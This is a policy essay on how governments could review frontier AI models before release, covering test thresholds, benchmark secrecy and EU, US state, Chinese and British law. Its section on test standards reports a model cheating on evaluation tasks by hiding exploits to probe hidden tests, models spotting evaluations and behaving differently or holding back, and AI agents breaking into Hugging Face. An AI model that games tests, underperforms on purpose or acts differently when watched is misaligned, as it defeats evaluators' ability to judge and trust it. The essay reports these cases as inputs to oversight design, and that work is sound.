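In an earlier version of this research, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems. The FDA publicly disputed the finding with its own figures, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs but no statistically significant difference. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency would not approve a drug that wasn't ready and could always refuse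 one. The researchers rechecked their numbers and stood by them, according to CTV News. One of the drugs in question was the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The bunching is well established, but its effect on safety is less certain. Drugs were not randomly assigned to early or late approval, and a drug may take until the deadline because it is difficult to review. The later study matched similar drugs to reduce this problem but acknowledges that it could not remove it. It also accepts that deadlines may have done more good than harm overall, because patients got useful drugs sooner.

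Removing the official deadline wouldn't necessarily end the rush either. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, even though no rule requires it. Cohen and colleagues reported in a later summary that December accounted for 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. If approvals were spread evenly, December would have about 8.5%. Drugs approved in these rushes also had more serious adverse effects, including deaths.

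Two differences make rushing a review riskier for AI models than for drugs, and one makes it less risky. An AI review lasts weeks instead of months, so a rushed final week is a larger share of it. A drug's harms show up in years of reports from doctors, but governments have no comparable system for learning that they cleared an AI model too quickly. However, a developer can repair safeguards after release much more easily than a company can change a drug.

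The simplest precaution is an earlier deadline for preliminary findings, perhaps on day 20 of 30, so that the developer and the agency don't first discuss conditions and repairs on the last day. Cohen and his co-authors propose two other precautions in a brief for the Cato Institute. A drug regulator could be required to spread its approvals more evenly, or it could put some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" and review them again before the final decision. The first would be hard to apply to AI models, because there are only a handful and companies launch them when they are ready. The second is more promising, because the trusted-partner stage could serve as the holding tank.

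### The first product of its kind

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first high-risk medical devices in new categories, such as the first coronary stent, spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process than the competitors that followed them. These figures imply a review of about 28 months for the first device and 21 months for a later one.

Stern put the cost of the delay at about 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* gives the figure as $6.7 million on top of an average of $94 million. Smaller companies were less likely to go first, probably because the wait was harder for them to afford.

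*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* found that approval times had little to do with a device's technical novelty, but fell substantially once the regulator had published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about what the regulator wanted to see, rather than from the time regulators needed to understand new technology. Stern has recommended that regulators publish guidance promptly and communicate better, according to the Smith School of Business.

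This is encouraging for anyone who wants faster AI reviews without weaker ones, since writing guidance is a small burden compared with months of delay. But regulators may write guidelines for categories they already understand well, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Successive AI models also differ from each other more than medical devices in one category do, and a new model can have dangerous abilities that the previous one lacked.

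AI guidance would also go out of date faster. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. An agency that took three months to turn the lessons of one review into written guidance would publish it after the next model was on sale. Guidance on procedure, such as what to submit, when the review period starts and what justifies an extension, would last much longer than guidance on particular tests, so an agency with little time should write the procedural guidance first.

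## What should a model be tested against, and should the standard be public?

Developers can learn from procedural guidance how a review will run, but not what their models have to achieve. People often call that requirement "the standard", a term that covers three things: the threshold that brings a model under review, the test that evaluators run, and the result that officials will accept. A government can settle any one of these without settling the others.

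Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's classified benchmark is both the threshold and the test, and section 3 does not describe an acceptable result. Gottheimer's bill lists subjects for the test (serious cyber threats and chemical, biological or radiological weapons) but leaves the threshold to later regulations. According to MeriTalk, the acceptable result under the bill would depend on what the NSA recommended in each case.

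### Which models to review

A developer can check a threshold based on computing power with simple arithmetic. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for every combination of a parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and a token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

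6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of this model would know, before paying for any training, that it fell just below that threshold and that training on a fifth more text would put it above.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, covers systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But cloud prices change, and if they halved, a new model as large as one the bill would cover today could fall below the threshold.

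The bill also has a revenue test, under which an operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. That test suits a law about shutting down systems already in wide use, but it would be useless in a review before release because a new system hasn't earned anything yet. A law could count the whole company's revenue instead, which would spare small firms the cost of a review. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a model that OpenAI had not yet released and so had not sold.

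If coverage depends on a capability threshold, a developer can only estimate in advance, from its smaller models, whether a new one will be covered. Most of the system under the June order is voluntary, but developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA could therefore label a company's model as covered without the company having asked.

| Threshold | Can a developer know before training? | What it may wrongly include | What it may miss |
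|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes, approximately | A large model with no dangerous skills | A small model trained on a stronger model's answers |
| Company revenue | Mostly, from last year's accounts | A rich company's harmless model | A well-funded start-up's model, or one that a small group gives away |
| Measured capability | No | A model that does well on test tasks but poorly in real attacks | A model whose skills the test fails to bring out, or whose dangers lie outside the subjects tested |

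Computing power and capability work better together than separately as criteria for deciding which models to review. A law could require every model above a certain amount of computing to take a short capability test, and send only those with worrying results to a full review. The developer would know before training that it faced at least the short test, and could keep a month free in case of a full review. The agency would also need the power to require testing of a smaller model when there was good evidence that it was dangerous, because developers could otherwise easily use distillation to get around the rule.

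### Why a score can't settle a release

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's AI safety institute published by the country's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74 to 89. If a rule set the limit at 85, nobody could say with confidence whether the model was above or below it. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing the range to about two points either way would take about 1,350 questions.

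Adding test questions doesn't help when evaluators disagree about what counts as a correct answer. METR had this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed METR's data on several of the most informative long tasks.

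If a law required a longer review for any model above 24 hours, Sol would need one under either of the other two methods but not under METR's usual one. Sol's rank would also depend on the method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while a figure above 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

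The right way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. An employer wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's work, and a model that steals the expected answer hasn't done it. A government worried about hacking should be much less willing to count cheating as a failure. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests, and breaking into a system in a way its designers didn't expect is close to the skill the government wants to measure. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an agency would have to specify the wording as well as the scoring rule before it could defend a numerical limit.

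Models can also recognise that they are taking a test. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Evaluators can detect this awareness if the model mentions it in its written reasoning. A model that doesn't mention it may still have noticed, and researchers are still looking for ways to measure unspoken awareness.

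A model's ability to spot tests is most worrying when evaluators are testing safeguards. A model that refuses a harmful request because it has spotted a test may comply with the same request from a real user. It could also hold back in a capability test and look weaker than it is. Both behaviors make the model seem safer than it is, so a good result deserves somewhat more suspicion than a bad one. Realistic tasks make tests harder to spot, but as cyber tests become more realistic, evaluators need to take more care to keep the model from attacking a real system.

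Even a perfectly accurate capability score would leave out how well the safeguards work, who will get access and whether the developer plans to publish the weights. A very capable model available only to 20 closely supervised partners may be safer than a weaker one with public weights. Officials therefore have to combine test results with these other facts, and a developer can predict the outcome only if it knows how they will do so.

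### Dangerous in itself, or more dangerous than what exists?

Much of that judgment turns on whether officials look at a model's absolute risk or at the risk it adds to what is already available. Suppose an attacker gets past a model's safeguards with probability *p*. An attacker who succeeds does harm *H*, and one who fails falls back on the best existing tool and does a smaller harm, *B*. If the developer had held the model back, the attacker would have done harm *B* anyway. The added risk from release is therefore

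*pH* + (1 − *p*)*B* − *B* = *p*(*H* − *B*),

while the absolute risk, meaning all the expected harm that comes through this model, is *pH*.

If *p* is 0.2, *H* is 50 and *B* is 45, the absolute risk is 10 and the added risk is only 1. Better safeguards that cut *p* to 0.05 would reduce the absolute risk by 7.5 but the added risk by only 0.75. An official who looks at absolute risk will therefore treat a weak safeguard as a serious fault, while one who looks at added risk will consider it minor unless the model is well ahead of its rivals. If nothing comparable exists, *B* is zero and the two measures agree. The formula assumes that release doesn't create new attackers, which may be wrong if the new model is much easier to use than the old tools.

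In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker public models could find the same flaws, which is an argument about added risk. METR compared GPT-5.6 Sol with existing models and also judged it against a fixed limit that doesn't depend on competitors. It concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy.

Added risk is a sensible guide to a single decision but works poorly over a long series of them. If every new model may be 10% more dangerous than the best one available, the tenth in a row can be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as dangerous as the original baseline without anyone breaking the rule. An added-risk standard also makes a developer's result depend on its competitors. A careless release by one company makes the next company's model easier to clear, and a withdrawal makes it harder. An absolute limit gives developers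 a steadier target, but it can block a model while an equally dangerous one stays on sale, which protects hardly anyone.

A workable rule might set an absolute limit for the gravest dangers, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and an added-risk test for everything else. The government would need to publish which models it uses for comparison and when it will next revise the list. This would slow the upward drift but not stop it.

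Officials would still have to say what safeguards are enough at each level of risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, calls for a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. It bases the scale on the US government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies would have six months to publish the scale. A developer could then look up the safeguards required at a given level and build them in before submitting the model. But the developer would have to determine its model's level through the kind of test that was inconclusive for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas a laboratory knows which pathogen it is handling.

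### What publishing the standard would give away

A developer that knows the standard can test early versions against it and fix problems before the review starts, which saves time. Stern found that medical devices were approved faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines, which suggests that the time saved could be large. Published criteria also let outsiders check whether officials treat similar models alike. Nobody could check this in June, when the government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI so differently.

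Outsiders can also correct a public standard. When CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark tests, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) provided findings on how reliably AI agents work. Researchers could not have sent such comments on the NSA's benchmark. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, participating companies will probably learn how their own models score, but their staff without security clearances may not.

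The arguments for secrecy are strongest for the test questions. Published questions tend to end up in the training data for later models, often by accident, and a model can then score well from memory. Some test authors add a "canary string", a unique marker that lets people search for the questions in training data. This helps to detect the problem but doesn't reliably prevent it. ISED adds that a developer can use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones, so holding back only a few would achieve little.

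Some test material is also dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help build a chemical weapon needs an answer key, which would contain instructions for building one. Attackers could also use a published list of jailbreaks that worked.

These reasons apply much less to the threshold. A government could describe it in words, for instance as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, and an attacker would learn almost nothing. Publishing a cut-off score is a little riskier because a developer could try to tune its model to score just below it, though it can't do this precisely with questions it has never seen. The NSA could therefore probably publish its threshold and keep its test secret.

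### Public methods and secret questions

NIST is trying a similar division. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026), in which developers can volunteer models for tests on data that outsiders haven't seen. NIST publishes each model's score with the task, the metric and a measure of uncertainty, but keeps the data to itself so that developers can't train on it. The programme started with three tests and results for one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in video, and NIST treats the models and data it receives as controlled information.

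This shows that a government agency can publish its metrics and scores without revealing the questions, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would survive a dispute. No launch depends on a genomics score, and NIST says its results are not endorsements and may not carry over to new tasks. NIST also tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which would not help a developer with a fixed launch date.

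For dangerous subjects, ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they built and checked their questions, and perhaps publish invented examples, while keeping the real questions private. Trusted governments and oversight bodies would get more detail, and the developer that has to fix the problem would get the full findings. A developer would then know the subjects, the style of question, the scoring method and the pass mark, but not the actual questions.

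Secret questions can also leak to the developer during testing. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's interface, as outside evaluators often do. An evaluator who sends secret questions that way has to trust the developer not to keep them. It would be safer to run the model on government computers or use the kind of secure computation that CAISI is exploring with OpenMined. An agency should also replace some of its questions after each review.

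A bad question is also harder to find if only a few officials can read it. Reviewers with security clearances could check the questions beforehand, and a developer could see the ones that decided its case and challenge any errors in the answer key. The agency would then have to retire those questions, but that seems worthwhile to let the developer contest a decision that could keep its product off the market.

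### When the test changes

Any useful test of frontier models will need frequent changes. The network's guide recommends numbering the versions of a test as programmers number software. After version 1.0.0, a significant redesign would be 2.0.0, an addition or adjustment 1.1.0, and a bug fix 1.0.1. An agency could attach a notice period to each kind of change. Bug fixes might apply at once, additions after two weeks and redesigns after 60 days. The agency would test each model with the version in force on the day its developer submitted it. Much longer notice periods would be a mistake, because the agency would be using an old test on models that the test's designers hadn't imagined.

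The agency would need an exception for emergencies. If evaluators discover a new kind of attack halfway through a review, they should test for it, but give written reasons and let the developer respond. New questions may also be harder than the ones they replace. To keep the standard consistent, the agency can run the old and new versions of the test on models it has already assessed, and adjust the new pass mark until each model gets the same verdict on both.

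Developers may still suspect that officials changed a secret test to catch a particular company. The agency can address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the questions and scoring rules before it receives the model. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash, but changing a single word in the file would change the hash. An auditor with access to the file could later recompute the hash to confirm that the file had not changed. The network's guide recommends a similar practice called preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments before they start work on the model.

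### What governments have published

Official guidance grew quickly in 2026, but nearly all of it concerns how to run a test well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guide to tests that software can grade. NIST's *New Report* introduced a February report on statistical methods for making benchmark results more valid. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented another draft, for organisations designing assessments around their own goals. In an overview of CAISI's work, NIST (2026) lists cyber, chemical and biological capabilities as the subjects of CAISI's national security tests. CAISI doesn't need a pass mark for any of these because it can't block a release.

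In February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that members of the international network agreed on general principles such as clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty, but not on what evaluators should share. The network's more detailed guide followed in July. One of its most useful rules is that evaluators should adjust their prompts on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and report results only from the rest. Otherwise the score partly reflects how much they tuned their prompts to those particular questions.

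But the guide excludes safeguard testing, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and the interpretation of results. Those omissions are understandable in a first document for outside evaluators, but they include most of what the US government and Anthropic argued about in June. Agents are the next topic, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October, UK AISI also published its own technical guidance on gaps in frontier evaluations, as Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

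### Does one government accept another's test?

The network's guidance is meant to make evaluations comparable, so that one institute can understand and check another's work. Developers would benefit more if passing a test in one country exempted them from taking the same test in another, but the guidance contains no promise of this. UK AISI helped test Fable 5, yet the United States still cut off British users, and no published rule required it to give the British results any weight.

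Governments have already tested AI agents together, in an exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). But accepting another country's result requires more trust than running a joint exercise, because officials would want to see the evidence behind it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Results from a classified cyber test would be among the hardest to share. National interest also matters. When NIST announced the network's consensus in February, it added that CAISI would keep advocating for US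 interests in the network.

Drug regulation offers a more modest precedent. The United States and the European Union accept many of each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. AI institutes could accept each other's test results for an agreed version of a model, tested under agreed conditions, while each government applied its own limit. A developer could then give the same results to the American, British and EU authorities and spend the remaining time on each government's own concerns. Some retesting would still be needed, because the network's members agree that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures.

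## What do laws already in force or enacted require, and how predictable are they?

Among the European Union, China and the three American states with frontier AI laws, only China makes a developer wait for an official answer before offering a model to the public. The others require developers to report on their own safety work, and rely on penalties or later intervention if that work falls short. Britain has no frontier AI law.

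### Releasing a model in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its strictest requirements for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations or the developer learns that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they will often have to send the notice before training ends.

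A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. A developer that disagrees with a designation has to wait six months before asking the Commission to reassess it. That is a long time in an industry where Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 after 73 days.

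Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce systemic risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, specifies what documents these duties involve and when they are due. The most important is the Safety and Security Model Report, which sets out the developer's risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must give this report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if it submits an interim report immediately and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

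Developers can therefore release a model before the AI Office responds, and in some cases before they submit the full report. The AI Office may start reading about a model on the day it is released.

The Code requires a developer to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer chooses the evaluators, which can be private firms. After release, it must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten.

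Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the legal duties behind it either way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission has warned that it may ask non-signatories for more information. Signing makes the AI Office's expectations easier to predict, which is probably a large part of the Code's appeal.

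### What the Commission can do afterwards

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code.

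Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The US government lacked this power in June 2026 and used export controls instead. When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons. Before imposing a measure, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes in the US case. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, so a European recall could also be sudden, but the developer would still be entitled to a hearing afterwards and a prompt review.

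Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

By December 2026 these powers were only four months old, so developers had very little enforcement practice to learn from. The Act specifies who can order a recall and how, but "systemic risk" is a broad term. Nobody outside the Commission can yet say with much confidence how serious a jailbreak would have to be before officials demanded a withdrawal.

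Developers that released models before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The extra time spares developers from reconstructing years of documents at short notice, but it also means that some older models do not yet have to meet the full rules.

### Three American states, nearly one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the EU threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text and the state threshold after about 167 trillion. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, so a developer can cross a threshold after the main training run.

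All three acts put their heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still provide a basic report and disclose serious incidents. But the acts' main penalty clauses name only large developers, which leaves little means of enforcing the smaller company's duties.

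| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Registration by large developers | None | Statement renewed every two years | Statement renewed every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
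| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's SB 53 set the pattern by requiring a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it measures catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it decides to release a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

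The developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card with the same information is enough. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

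For any model above the threshold, SB 53 would now forbid a delay like Google's with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, unless the company could show that an "experimental" release was mainly for development or evaluation, which the act doesn't count as deployment. Under the same definition, a trusted partner that uses a model to repair its own systems is a third-party user, so the report is probably due when the first partner gets access, weeks before the public does. Lending the model to a government evaluator doesn't trigger the report.

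California does not test frontier models or set a pass mark. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, so it largely writes the standard that the attorney general will enforce. This makes the law very predictable for the developer but also weakens it, because a company that makes specific promises is easier to sue than one that makes vague ones. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can complain, but only after the change takes effect.

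### New York adds registration and an active regulator

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature rewrote the act to follow California's closely, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

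Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act doesn't require the state to approve it or examine a model. The state can fine a company that fails to file $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Registered companies also share the cost of running the office that oversees them.

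That office, known as DIGIT, is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It had hired its first full-time employee only that September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), so it may struggle at first to do more than receive documents. The attorney general has set up a separate unit to enforce the act. Her office has also encouraged employees of AI companies to report wrongdoing, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

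A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it may have to report while still investigating. A company working in all three states will in practice need to meet the 72-hour limit everywhere, since it would be odd to report an incident to New York and wait another week to tell California. All three states require notice to a suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

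Deciding what to report is harder than meeting the deadline. The three acts define a critical safety incident in almost the same words:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

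SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nothing in the public accounts suggests deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage, so OpenAI's duty to report probably depended on the last category. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much that raised the risk of a catastrophe. The definition can therefore leave it unclear whether a developer must report an incident that plainly deserves a government's attention.

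DIGIT can settle some of these questions by rule, and the act allows it to consider additional reporting and publication requirements. State guidance already sets quarterly deadlines for the reports on internal use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler reported. The act's rule-making clause expressly mentions only additional reporting and publication, so a compulsory kill switch would probably need another law. Still, developers can't assume that today's duties will be the only ones in 2028.

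New York has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. This brings the state closer to doing its own testing. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre unreleased models, so the centre could test a model before release only with the developer's consent.

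### Illinois requires auditors, and California prepares to check them

Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual independent audit as a significant step beyond California and New York. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the audit this separate start date, but some summaries of the law wrongly give 2027 for every requirement.

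Under the final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements on frameworks and reports, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out. The act doesn't require the auditor to test the model. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

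A developer may pay its auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. This clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether it would rule out Faculty, the embedded evaluator whose owner, Accenture, had a joint business group with Anthropic.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that no developer has to use one. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

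A company that pays for an audit under one of the identified standards gets a modest legal benefit. If someone sues it over harm caused by its AI system, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. An earlier idea was to give audited companies much stronger protection from lawsuits. This would have made their legal risk easier to predict, but it would also have given them a strong incentive to choose a lenient auditor.

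AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors' conduct. It provides for a public registry by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the AI audits the law covers, and they must avoid conflicts of interest. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. Illinois's audits will have begun a year earlier, so the first auditors of frontier developers will start work before California's checks on the profession exist.

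### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to models that a company develops or uses only internally. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators treat public chatbots as such services.

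An April 2023 draft explicitly required the assessment before a service opened to the public. The final version dropped those words and referred to other national rules instead. Regulators have still required the process to be completed before public launch, so a foreign lawyer who read only the Measures could easily underestimate how strict the system is.

The company first assesses its own service and submits the results, along with test questions and information on its training data, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Local officials review the documents and test the model, then the national office reviews the application. A company that builds a product on someone else's approved model can register locally through a simpler process.

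China publishes much more of its standard than the United States does. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document listing 31 risks, including discrimination, infringement of people's rights and content that violates "core socialist values". A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

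Those figures give developers a target, but developers still can't be certain of passing. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024), an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the company failed its first attempt without a clear explanation. It asked other companies for advice, adjusted the model and passed on its second attempt, in a process that took months. The company may have applied before the committee published its figures. But many of these tests involve a political judgment about what is "acceptable", and a developer can't tell from a percentage how officials will mark a difficult answer.

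There is little evidence on how long approval takes, because the regulator publishes approvals but not application dates. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, 16 days after the Measures took effect. Part of that wait was for the rules to take effect. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, including 238 that year, or about 20 a month. The system can evidently handle many applications, but these totals don't show how long each one took.

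The older rules on algorithm filing give officials 30 working days once an application is complete, but the Measures set no such limit for the full generative AI review. Politics can also delay approval, regardless of a model's test results. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that applications from Apple and Alibaba for AI features had stalled at the regulator amid trade tension between China and the United States.

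China therefore requires government testing before release, but the tests mostly check what a service will write to the public. A model could pass them and still be extremely good at finding software flaws, the capability that brings a model under the American order.

### Britain's missing statute

No British act gives UK AISI the power to demand models for testing, so it tests them by agreement. Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new Labour government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". More than two years later there was no act, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A developer can plan a British launch without a statutory review,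 but it has no text from which to predict what a future review would require.

### The five questions under each law

| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the regime cover my model? | Usually clear before training ends, though the Commission can add smaller models | Clear from computing power, with heavier duties based on last year's revenue | Clear for most public chatbots, less so for services with little influence on opinion |
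| How long will the review take? | No review to wait for | No review to wait for | No published limit for the full process, and months in a reported case |
| What will evaluators test against? | The developer's own risk limits, under the Code. No published pass mark for the Commission's evaluations | The developer's own framework. No state test | Published risks and pass rates, but officials judge the answers |
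| What can follow from the result? | Required repairs, restriction, recall or a fine | Civil penalties, but no power in these acts to block a release | Approval, or changes and another attempt |
| Can the government reopen the decision? | Yes, on stated grounds and normally after a hearing | There is no clearance to reopen, but the attorney general can sue over later breaches | Yes, under broad powers, and major changes can need a new filing |

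Timing looks predictable under the American and European laws because no one has to approve a launch. A developer launching in California needs only a finished report and a launch date. But it also goes without a review, which might have produced an official finding it could show to customers or a court.

### How much certainty does a statute bring?

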